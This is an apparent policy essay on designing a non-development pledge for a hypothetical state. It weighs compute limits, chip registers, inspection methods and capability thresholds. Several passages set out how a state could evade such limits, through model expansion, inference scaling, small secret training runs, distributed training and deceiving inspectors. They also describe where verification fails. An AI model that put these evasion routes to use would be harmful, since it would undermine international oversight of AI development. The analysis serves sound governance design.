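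Counting all fine-tuning is also impractical. Pistillo and Villalobos note that it typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training, and that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of a single family, Meta's Llama. They suggest ignoring fine-tuning until it adds up to 15% of the original computation, a figure they get from a scaling law. A 2% drop in prediction error is about the smallest that stands out from random variation, and on the curve they use, it takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the computation, or 14.4% more. I would not put this exemption in a pledge, because the calculation assumes that computation spent on fine-tuning has the same effect as more pre-training. Fine-tuning uses chosen examples and can improve a model a lot with little computation. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a case where 0.1% to 1% extra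 computation drastically improved a model's results.

The limit also has to specify whether failed runs count. Suppose a run goes wrong at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the engineers go back to a copy they saved at 5 × 10²³. The lost 10²³ FLOP contributed nothing to the finished model. But inspectors who multiply the number of chips by the time they ran will include it in their total, and they can't easily tell a real failure from an experiment whose results the laboratory kept. The safer rule is to count all computation from the start of the project, including failures. The director would then have to plan runs well below the limit, but that is a small drawback compared with the benefit of a total that others can check.

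Synthetic data is text that a model writes for another model to learn from. Writing it takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a trillion tokens from a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 7 × 10²² operations. If the laboratory kept only the best tenth of the text and still wanted a trillion tokens, it would need ten times as many operations, about three-quarters of a 10²⁴ limit. The EU's recital includes this computation. The MIRI draft's definition seems to leave it out, because the model that writes the text does not change while writing. The laboratory might also buy the text from a foreign developer's model, a form of distillation that a FLOP limit works badly for, because the laboratory would have no way to know how many operations went into the text.

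In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at its tasks are inference, and only the adjustments to its weights are training. The attempts can take most of the computation, so a laboratory that counted only the adjustments could report a small fraction of what it used. The pledge should therefore state that the limit covers both.

Developers can use model expansion to get around a limit even when they count their computation honestly. They train a small model, add new parameters to make it larger, and continue training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, this saved between 20% and 76% of the computation, depending on the method. At the upper end, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would otherwise take 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-R1's run. Pistillo and Villalobos propose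 a lower limit for developers who use the technique. But most of the experiments used small models from a few years ago, and the saving varies so much between methods that any fixed reduction in the limit would be wrong for most runs. A cumulative rule would at least count the computation used to train the small model.

### Why a fixed limit permits more each year

Model expansion is part of a general trend. Researchers keep finding better ways to train models, and developers get better at choosing data. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, which is a 27-fold reduction over three years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods. Even if the pledging state kept to the same limit throughout, its best lawful model would improve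 as much as if the partners had raised the limit 27-fold.

The same arithmetic applies to the lower threshold. In a little more than four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which the MIRI draft lets anyone do without telling the regime, would achieve what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors would have had little warning. Aguirre quotes a somewhat slower rate for image recognition, 2.5 times a year, but warns in *Keep the Future Human* that if this rate also held for the most capable systems, a limit on computation would not be useful for very long.

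The threefold figure is probably out of date. MIRI wrote that newer data showed a much faster trend but gave no number. Drafters should therefore plan for more than a threefold gain. If the true rate were tenfold a year, a 10²⁴ run after three years would match a 10²⁷ run today, the highest threshold for a ban in any of the four proposals.

Whether a fixed limit keeps working as training methods improve depends on what the partners mean by "frontier". If they want the state to stay behind the leaders, the limit may work for a long time, because the leaders benefit from the same discoveries and use far more computation. If they want to keep the state below a fixed level of danger, the limit starts to fail as soon as they sign it. A non-development pledge is more exposed to this problem than MIRI's worldwide halt, which would stop research into better training everywhere. If a pledge bound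 only the follower states, the leading companies would continue that research, and the invented state's laboratory could read whatever they published.

### Using more computation after training

A state can also stay below the limit by training a smaller model and running it for longer. The model might write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or it might try a problem a thousand times, and another program might then pick the best attempt. Both are inference, so a limit on training doesn't cover them.

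Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation for an answer can make up for roughly 100 times less training. Most abilities stop improving beyond that point, but in mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more computation per answer can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. In one mathematics test they describe, ten times as many attempts helped as much as five times as much training. These are rough figures from 2024 and earlier. The substitution works best where a program can check the answers, because extra attempts help little if nobody can tell which one is right.

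By using more computation to answer, the invented state's lawful 10²⁴ model might perform on some tasks like a 10²⁶ model that answers at once. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) uses the same hundredfold gap as an illustration and finds that the main existing thresholds, in Europe and the United States, do not count inference. The state would have to pay for the extra computation with every answer. That would be ruinous for a chatbot with millions of users but affordable for a small team looking for weaknesses in a foreign power grid, which is the kind of use that worries the partners most.

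Drafters could try to count inference too. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert any unusually heavy use of a model into an equivalent amount of training computation and add it to the model's total. But the director can't know that total when the training run starts, because it depends on how people use the model years later. Aguirre's simpler approach in *Keep the Future Human* caps all the computation that goes into a model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which a model may run at 10²⁰ operations a second. The invented state's whole stock of chips reaches only a tenth of that speed, so the speed cap would not affect it. A speed cap low enough to affect the state would also restrict the hospitals and ministries that rely on the same chips.

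Verification would be harder still. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. A pledging state that wanted to cheat would be in that position. Scher and colleagues chose to limit training partly because controls on inference would have to be more invasive. I think a pledge should also limit training rather than inference and accept the loophole this leaves, but set the training limit lower to allow for it.

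### Lowering the limit

The limit could be lowered over time to offset better training methods. If methods become three times as efficient each year, holding a state to the capability that 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today would require lowering the limit to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 3.7 × 10²² after three. The invented state's chips could complete a training run of 3.7 × 10²² FLOP in about two hours.

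Somebody has to decide when to lower the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts meet regularly, use a broad set of ability tests, and reduce the limit accordingly when a new model matches an older one with less computation. They admit that nobody has worked out which tests to use, and that the panel would need a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The EU lets the European Commission amend its threshold without passing a new law. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, approves it.

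A pledging state would have good reason to dislike the MIRI procedure, since two foreign governments could tighten its obligations without its consent. A timetable in the pledge itself would be more predictable, because the director would know each year's limit in advance. For instance, the limit might fall to a third of its previous value every year, unless the panel found that progress had been slower.

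An early draft of California's SB 1047 tried to avoid the problem by basing the limit on expected performance. It covered any model trained with enough computation that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Such a rule never needs updating, but it requires the director to predict a model's performance before the run, which a limit on computation was supposed to make unnecessary. The final version of the bill dropped the performance test.

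The limit cannot be lowered indefinitely. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips, the hardest task in *How to Catch a GPU*, becomes intractable as the computation needed for a violation shrinks. A limit below 10²² FLOP would also start to restrict hobbyists and students. And a lower limit does not affect models that the state trained lawfully under the old one.

### Approved methods and banned research

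The partners could try to restrict training methods instead of lowering the limit. The MIRI draft does this with a list of approved techniques, which applies to runs above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors check the training code against the list before the run. "Techniques" includes the model's design, the learning algorithm and the ways of selecting or generating data. If the list works, the laboratory can read about a discovery made abroad but cannot use it in a large run, and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2029 will be about as capable as one trained with the same amount in 2026.

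The drafters should be careful about combining the list with a falling limit. The national-language model, for example, needs 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the limit falls to 3.3 × 10²³ after a year and the laboratory may use new methods, it can legally train an equally good model with about 2 × 10²³. If it may use only the old methods, it can no longer train the model, and the pledge pushes the state below the level it accepted at signature. It makes more sense to lower the limit only as fast as the regime adds new techniques to the list.

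The list also has weaknesses. It does not apply to training runs below 10²² operations, and those runs become more useful every year. Inspectors would have to understand the code well enough to recognise a new idea that has been given an old name. The state would also have to show its code and data to officials from the two countries whose companies have most to gain from seeing them, although the draft bars inspectors from taking data away.

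Scher and colleagues go further and would restrict four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread training over scattered chips, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications would remain unrestricted. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea but think it is necessary here, because AI becomes more capable through both more computation and better algorithms, and limiting only one would still allow progress through the other.

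They argue that such a ban is feasible because few people do the work that matters. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But they count around 70,000 people at the leading AI conferences and millions with a basic technical knowledge of the field. A small group with a new idea and ordinary computers would be very hard to find. The American precedents they cite do not settle whether a ban is feasible either. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violates free speech.

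In a worldwide halt, a ban on research may well be necessary, for the reason Scher and colleagues give. In a pledge by one middle-sized state, it would achieve little, because most of the discoveries that weaken the limit will come from leading companies in countries that have not promised to stop. The state's universities would lose a field of research, and the laboratory would still learn the new methods from abroad. An approved list covers the use of a method in a large run, which the partners can observe. A narrower research rule might still be worth having for work meant to defeat the pledge, such as techniques for training one model across many small, unmonitored groups of chips.

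## Limits on computing hardware, and how a forbidden training run would be detected

A limit on training computation works only if other countries can find out how much a state has used. After a run ends, the chips are used for other work, and nothing outside the building shows what they did before. So verifiers watch the chips, which come from a few factories and stay in service for years. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres, which may be hard to detect.

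The same facts suggest a different pledge, in which the state limits the hardware it holds. Inspectors who arrive a month after a secret training run may find no evidence of it, but they will probably still find the chips. If holding undeclared chips is itself a breach, the inspectors don't need to prove how the chips were used.

### Limiting the chips instead of the run

The simplest hardware limit would cap the number of chips in the country. Scher and colleagues assume that chips process 8-bit numbers at half their top speed. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 H100-days, which could be 11,700 H100s for one day or one H100 for 32 years. The cap would have to be 32 H100-equivalents to stop the invented state from finishing such a run within a year. The state would be very unlikely to sign such a pledge, because it would have to give up more than 99% of its 5,000 chips, including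 those that run its hospitals' software.

The MIRI draft therefore lets owners keep their chips but restricts where they can keep them. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that the state has declared and the regime monitors. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them, or if they work together on a task. An unmonitored owner with 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft's monitoring of training begins, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues admit that they chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are even harder to find, and say the limit may have to drop to 8.

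The state would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared sites and hand over a register of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the regime would have to approve each move. Broken chips would count as working until the regime certified their destruction. The national laboratory could probably keep its machines where they are. A university with 100 chips would have to move them to a larger centre, and its researchers would use them remotely, as many already do.

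Other drafts limit computing speed. Aguirre's cap is 10²⁰ operations a second, and Koopmanschap and Barten list a lower cap of 10¹⁹ from the plan by Miotti and colleagues. At 16-bit precision, these caps correspond to about 100,000 and 10,000 H100 chips. Oversight begins at a hundredth of each cap.

A speed cap only determines how long a forbidden run would take. At half the permitted speed, a cluster would need more than six years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP under the cap of Miotti and colleagues, and about 230 days under Aguirre's. Both plans ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP, so the caps give the authorities time to notice a forbidden run. But the same clusters would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.3 days and under six hours, respectively, so neither cap would support a pledge with a limit that low. Speed also depends on the number format. The invented state's chips run at about half the lower cap on 16-bit numbers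 and almost exactly at that cap on 8-bit numbers.

A state that is allowed to keep chips could still go back on its pledge. If it expelled the inspectors, the laboratory could finish a 10²⁴ run in 2.3 days. Arms controllers call this interval the breakout time. Destroying chips would lengthen it, but Scher and colleagues were not convinced that this was worth losing the chips' other uses. A pledging state's partners could instead limit its chip imports to replacements and modest growth.

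### Checking the sites a state declares

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into checking that a state has accurately described the uses it declares and checking that there are no others. To check for undeclared uses at a known data centre, inspectors take the operator's list of what the chips did and confirm as much of it as they can. The hours still unaccounted for must be too few for a forbidden training run.

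To enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for nearly all chip use. The invented state's chips provide 3.6 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a 10²⁴ FLOP run needs about 280,000, or 8% of them. Inspectors who could explain 90% of the month's use would still not have ruled out a breach, and the unexplained hours would add up from month to month. A run the size of GPT-4's would need 5.6 million chip-hours, more than the whole country has in a month, so inspectors could rule one out with far less complete records. Baker and colleagues' methods are meant for these larger projects, which occupy thousands of chips for several months.

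The oldest method is to send inspectors, who compare the serial numbers in the racks with the register, usually for a random sample. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how this can fail. According to a 2026 indictment in New York, three men connected with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, while one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of their hosts against names submitted in advance, look for tampered labels and test that the machines actually run. Inspectors can also verify a working chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it, which is harder to fake than a sticker.

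A visit confirms that the chips are there but shows little about what they were used for the week before. To check that, inspectors can re-run some of the declared work. During training, the operator regularly saves copies of the model and records which data came next. The inspectors repeat the training between two of these copies and check whether they get the same result. Even an exact match confirms only the work the operator declared. The re-run also requires a computer both sides trust, because the state will not want its code and data on a foreign machine, and the inspectors will not rely on a machine the state controls. Scher and Thiergart call such a trusted data centre "a tall order".

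Measurements from outside the chips could reveal other work. A power meter shows roughly how heavily a data centre is being used, but it can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Software that combines power readings with data on network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to fool it.

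Network taps would record the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at a simpler place, the link between the whole data centre and the outside world. This method would give inspectors raw evidence of how a known cluster was used, but it would not help them find unknown clusters.

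Inspectors could also make training impractical on some chips. With current methods, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that only run one. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the rest. Each group could still run models but couldn't contribute much to a large training run. This would suit the invented state's hospitals and ministries, which mainly run existing models, and it needs only small changes to existing equipment. The restriction will become less effective as researchers find ways to train with less communication.

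In principle, the chips could count their own operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and an owner who wanted to cheat might alter the readings. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

The table shows how ready each method is. The ratings for whistleblowers, interviews and network taps come from Baker and colleagues, and the others from Ansari.

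| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and working | Usable now |
| Power meters | Roughly how hard a site is working | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of concealment | Usable now, but nobody knows how well they work |
| Chip register | Who should have which chip | Near-term |
| Location by signal delay | Whether a chip is where it should be | Near-term |
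| Re-running declared work | Whether the declarations are true | Needs research |
| Network taps between chips | What a cluster did | Needs research |
| Secure counters on chips | How many operations a chip performed | Needs research |

The methods that could measure a training run directly are the least ready. Until they mature, the regime would need inspectors permanently on site and cameras in the server rooms. Other industries accept this kind of access. According to Scher and colleagues, every commercial nuclear plant in the United States has two resident government inspectors. If inspectors still couldn't rule out forbidden training, the MIRI draft would require the state to switch off the chips. The invented state should think carefully about that clause before signing, because its hospitals might depend on the same chips.

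### Finding the sites it does not declare

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They think known methods can solve the first two, at least technically. In the worst case, inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site, and governments can halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips, but there is no similar fallback for finding undeclared chips.

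Sales records are a good start for finding chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. But inspectors may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had located the facilities for only 15% of the chips, although it was looking just for large facilities.

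Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission. They are reliable above about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s need. A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every facility above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. Larger sites are easier to spot mostly because of their cooling. Ten thousand H100s need large water-cooled equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A thousand need only the kind of air-cooled machinery found on hospitals and hotels, and a hundred fit in a shipping container. Electricity records are also less useful for smaller sites, because more ordinary customers use similar amounts of power.

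These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't fully rule out a secret facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal. They also warn that the 10,000 figure is based on a single piece of open research. Intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues think these agencies could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s.

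For anything smaller, the MIRI draft relies mainly on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and payments to owners who come forward. It allows one day to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten days for those above 1,000, a hundred days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. Each deadline falls just before the smallest cluster in its group could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but a much larger cluster in the same group could finish well before the deadline. An owner with 9,000 chips would have ten days to register and would need only 1.3 days for the run.

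### Why the safest limits are the hardest to check

The smallest site that satellites can reliably find is large enough to break the MIRI limit quickly. Ten thousand H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. The draft requires a state to let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and most of the run could be over by then.

A cheat who took longer could use far fewer chips. The table assumes a secret 90-day run and the same chip speed as before.

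| Limit on training | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 | 0.13 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 | 1.3 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 13,000 | 13 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 130,000 | 130 megawatts |

A state that secretly trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP or more would need a site that satellites could probably detect. A 10²⁴ FLOP run would need a site using about a hundredth of the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Outsiders therefore cannot use satellites to check a limit low enough to keep a state well away from the frontier, and any limit they could check this way would allow a model trained with several times the computation of GPT-4. Each time the partners lower the limit to offset better training methods, violations become harder to detect.

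Raising the limit to make verification easier would legalise the models that the pledge is meant to prevent. It would be better to keep the low limit and rely on counting chips, since a register may show that 130 chips are missing even if they can't be seen from space.

### Whether a small importer is easier to check

The invented state makes no chips, so it bought all 5,000 from foreign sellers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the regime tracks every new chip, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. A great power such as China is a harder case because it has an emerging chip industry, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought in between 100,000 and a million H100s.

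Inspections are easier to arrange as well. The MIRI draft permits up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, which would cover a much larger share of the facilities in a middle-sized state than in the United States. Every member of the Executive Council must agree to each inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory, but a pledging state would have no veto. This makes the state's compliance easier to verify, though its government may well find the arrangement unfair.

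The state's small size also makes verification harder. Its entire stock would draw only about 5 megawatts, so satellites might miss it even if all the chips were in one building. Worldwide totals wouldn't help much either, because about a million chips may remain unaccounted for, 200 times as many as the state owns. The partners would depend almost entirely on knowing which chips had entered the country and whether they were still there.

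Import records are incomplete. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and distributors, who pass many on to small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald consider it unfeasible to track every chip through this network, and documents can be forged. American export records show how many chips a company has shipped to a customer, but they don't prove that the customer still has them.

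One proposed remedy is for an inspector to pick serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate, where staff check and return them. If the invented state had secretly moved 500 of its 5,000 registered chips out of reach, 30 requests would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. If it had moved only 130, enough for the 90-day run, the inspectors would need about 115 requests for a 95% chance. One American computing centre replaced about 0.45% of its chips a year because of failures. At that rate, the invented state would replace 22 or 23 a year, so 115 requests would be a real nuisance, though a tolerable one if the inspectors lent replacements. The method cannot detect chips that were never registered.

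Location checks would be less disruptive. A trusted server sends a chip a signal that only that chip can answer correctly, and measures how long the answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. Engineers have built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The check works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it would miss a theft in transit. A capable state might also interfere with the timing.

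A country can depend on foreign technology and still deceive inspectors, as Iraq did. In the late 1980s and early 1990s the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, which Avellar and Grunewald attribute partly to the agency's focus on the facilities that Iraq had declared. The agency later began to plan inspections using everything it knew about a country, including its general nuclear capabilities. For AI, that would mean asking whether a laboratory's best engineers have disappeared from public view, or whether the state has bought cooling equipment that no declared site needs.

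An importer like the invented state should still be easier to verify than a great power, if the first count of its chips is accurate and its suppliers belong to the regime. A single large seller outside the regime would undo much of this advantage, and so would renting chips from foreign cloud companies. Those companies already record chips and hours for billing, and Ansari considers the records usable for monitoring now, but each company's records cover only its own customers.

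### Countermeasures to training across many sites

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that spreading training over many small sites weakens any rule based on cluster size. A pledge that relied only on the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would therefore be unsafe, however well inspectors monitored the larger sites.

The main countermeasure is to track individual chips wherever they are. Spreading a run out is less efficient, so it takes more chips, and a register that covers most of the world's stock makes them harder to obtain unnoticed. Rahman would combine the register with location checks. If many chips stopped reporting at once, the authorities would know something was wrong even before they found them. Older chips without the necessary software would remain a gap while they stay in use.

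The definition of a cluster could also include memory. The MIRI draft defines a cluster only by how fast its chips calculate, but their memory determines how large a model they can hold. Rahman proposes requiring registration for any cluster that exceeds the equivalent of 16 H100s in either speed or memory, which would set the memory threshold at 1,280 gigabytes. This would raise the cost of a secret 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly half and force the organisers to use more sites, though it would not stop evasion. Ordinary research workstations would stay below the threshold.

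More sites mean more people who buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them might report the training. Whistleblower programmes can start immediately because they need no new technology. An American programme for financial crime pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and Rahman suggests something similar for secret training. The MIRI draft would also offer whistleblowers asylum. Financial investigators can look for large, unexplained purchases by companies. When inspectors find one site, the evidence there may lead them to others, so they should be ready to visit several at the same time.

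These measures work better against companies than against governments. Rahman rates the chip register and whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups. Against a state, Rahman lowers the register to medium and whistleblower programmes to low, because a government can intimidate its staff and foreign programmes have trouble reaching them. Surprise inspections and the memory threshold are rated medium in both cases. If the invented state's own laboratory were the suspect, its partners would have to rely mostly on the register and their right to inspect, so the pledge should include both from the start.

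## A limit on what the model can do

Under a capability limit, the state promises not to develop a model that can do certain things or performs above a certain level, however it trains the model. This directly restricts what the partners fear, while limits on computation and chips are only proxies for it. Better training methods make a FLOP limit more permissive each year, but they would not weaken a capability limit. A capability limit would also cover gains that come after pre-training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns against tying rules to pre-training computation, because reinforcement learning and the computation used to run a model now matter more.

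The drawback is that somebody has to test the model, and nobody can do that until the laboratory has at least partly trained it.

### The thresholds developers set for themselves

AI companies already use a kind of capability limit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds that nine of the twelve developers whose safety policies it compares set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The table paraphrases three companies' thresholds for chemical and biological weapons as of December 2025. Anthropic's and Microsoft's thresholds also cover nuclear and radiological weapons.

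| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons | Substantially helps a moderately well-funded state weapons programme |
| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a threat without human help |
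| Microsoft | Meaningfully helps an expert with a new threat, or a moderately skilled person with a known one | Meaningfully helps an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for unskilled people |

Crossing one of these thresholds does not usually require a company to give up the model. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards before release for models that reach its lower threshold, and during development for those that reach its higher one. Eight of the twelve policies, though, include conditions for halting development. Drafters of a pledge could use the companies' threshold definitions and make crossing a threshold a breach of the pledge.

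But words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave a lot to judgement. A company interprets its own policy and can rewrite it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records new thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A pledging state's partners would be unlikely to let it revise its own limits.

Even people with good access can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, used Anthropic's private data to review the company's assessment of automated AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI research,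 which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes as AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the announcement was about the company's research as a whole and the earlier judgement was about a single model. A pledge would have to specify whether its threshold applies to a single model or to a company's research as a whole.

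### Drafting a limit for the invented state

A clause on named abilities might read: "The state shall not train a model that significantly helps people with a basic scientific education to make a biological weapon, that can disable a power grid without expert help, or that doubles the pace of AI research at the national laboratory." This wording is close to the actual danger and leaves the laboratory free to train its national-language model at any size, as long as the model lacks these abilities.

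But proving a breach would take an experiment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without it. The testers then compare success rates. Suppose 4 of 20 people succeed without the model and 8 of 20 with it. That difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%, the testers would need about 80 people in each group.

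The clause also doesn't cover abilities that nobody thought to name. Only some developers' policies cover mass persuasion or a model's ability to copy itself to other servers. The laboratory could remove biology and computer security from the training data and build a model near the frontier in everything else. Partners who fear only weapons might accept that, but partners who want the state to stay away from the frontier would not.

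A general score avoids the need for a list. The clause might read: "The state shall not train a model that scores above 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index." The research group Epoch AI calculates this index by combining results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. If the cap were 155, the model would be within the limit on the best estimate but over it at the top of the interval. The pledge would have to specify which figure counts, because using the bottom of the interval would favour the state and using the top would favour its partners.

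An average score can also miss a system that is dangerous in one area. Brundage and colleagues note that training on certain kinds of data might produce such a system, even if it scores poorly on general tests. They suggest using several thresholds, any one of which would bring a system under the rules.

A limit on task length is easier for a minister to understand: "The state shall not train a model that completes, at least half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person four hours." To measure this, testers time skilled people on a range of tasks, have the model try the same tasks, and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, compared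 with about one hour for the best models in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a four-hour limit would put the state about ten months behind the best public models today, and much further behind in a year.

METR's tasks are largely about software, so the measure provides little information about the model's abilities in biology. A 50% success rate also understates how useful the model is to an attacker who can check the answers and try again. At that rate, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 75% of the time.

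Finally, the limit could rise as the best models improve: "The state shall not train a model less than twelve months behind the best publicly available one." Brundage and colleagues similarly define frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The director would at least have a definite point of comparison, the best public model of a year ago. Testers could run both models on the same tasks with the same tools, which would cancel out some errors in the tests.

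A fixed delay doesn't produce a fixed gap in ability, though. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model a year behind can do tasks only a tenth as long as the frontier model can, but if they doubled every seven months, it could do tasks about three-tenths as long. The pace can also change suddenly. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months with its Claude Mythos Preview model. The leading companies also have unreleased models, so the director can only measure the distance to the public frontier.

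This clause would fail badly if the leaders paused development. After twelve months, the best public model would be a year old, and the pledging state could lawfully match it. A regime meant to make restraint possible among the leaders would therefore also need a fixed ceiling, which would require one of the other three measures.

### Learning the answer in time

MIRI objects that under a capability limit, a test may come too late to contain the model. This objection is less serious for a non-development pledge than for a worldwide halt, because a forbidden model in the invented state would probably resemble models that the leading countries already run, rather than being new to the world. But the state could hide a copy of the weights before anyone tested them, so the partners would still want to know about the model before a test.

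The laboratory could test the model during training. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training where appropriate, and to continue developing a model only if the remaining risks stayed below their thresholds. Laboratories already save copies of the weights during training, which testers could examine.

A state with 5,000 chips would need only a day and a half to train its national-language model, so testing after each tenth of the run would mean a test about every three and a half hours. Automatic benchmarks can run that often, but a trial with 160 novices would take weeks. The laboratory would have to pause the run, use the chips for other work, and resume from the saved weights after the trial.

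A half-trained model also does badly on tests because pre-training teaches it to continue text, and it has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools. Testers would need to train each saved copy a little further before testing it, or they would underestimate the finished model.

Developers could also predict the result of a training run. Belfield (2025) suggests in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that they declare the run's expected dates, FLOP, training data and capability before it begins. Scaling laws link these quantities, so others can check whether they are consistent. If the invented state booked all its chips for six months and declared a modest language model, inspectors would ask why it needed nearly 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

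Predicting a particular ability is much harder, because scaling laws forecast only how well a model predicts text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of prediction error. Belfield also accepts that surprises will happen, so he wants monitoring during training.

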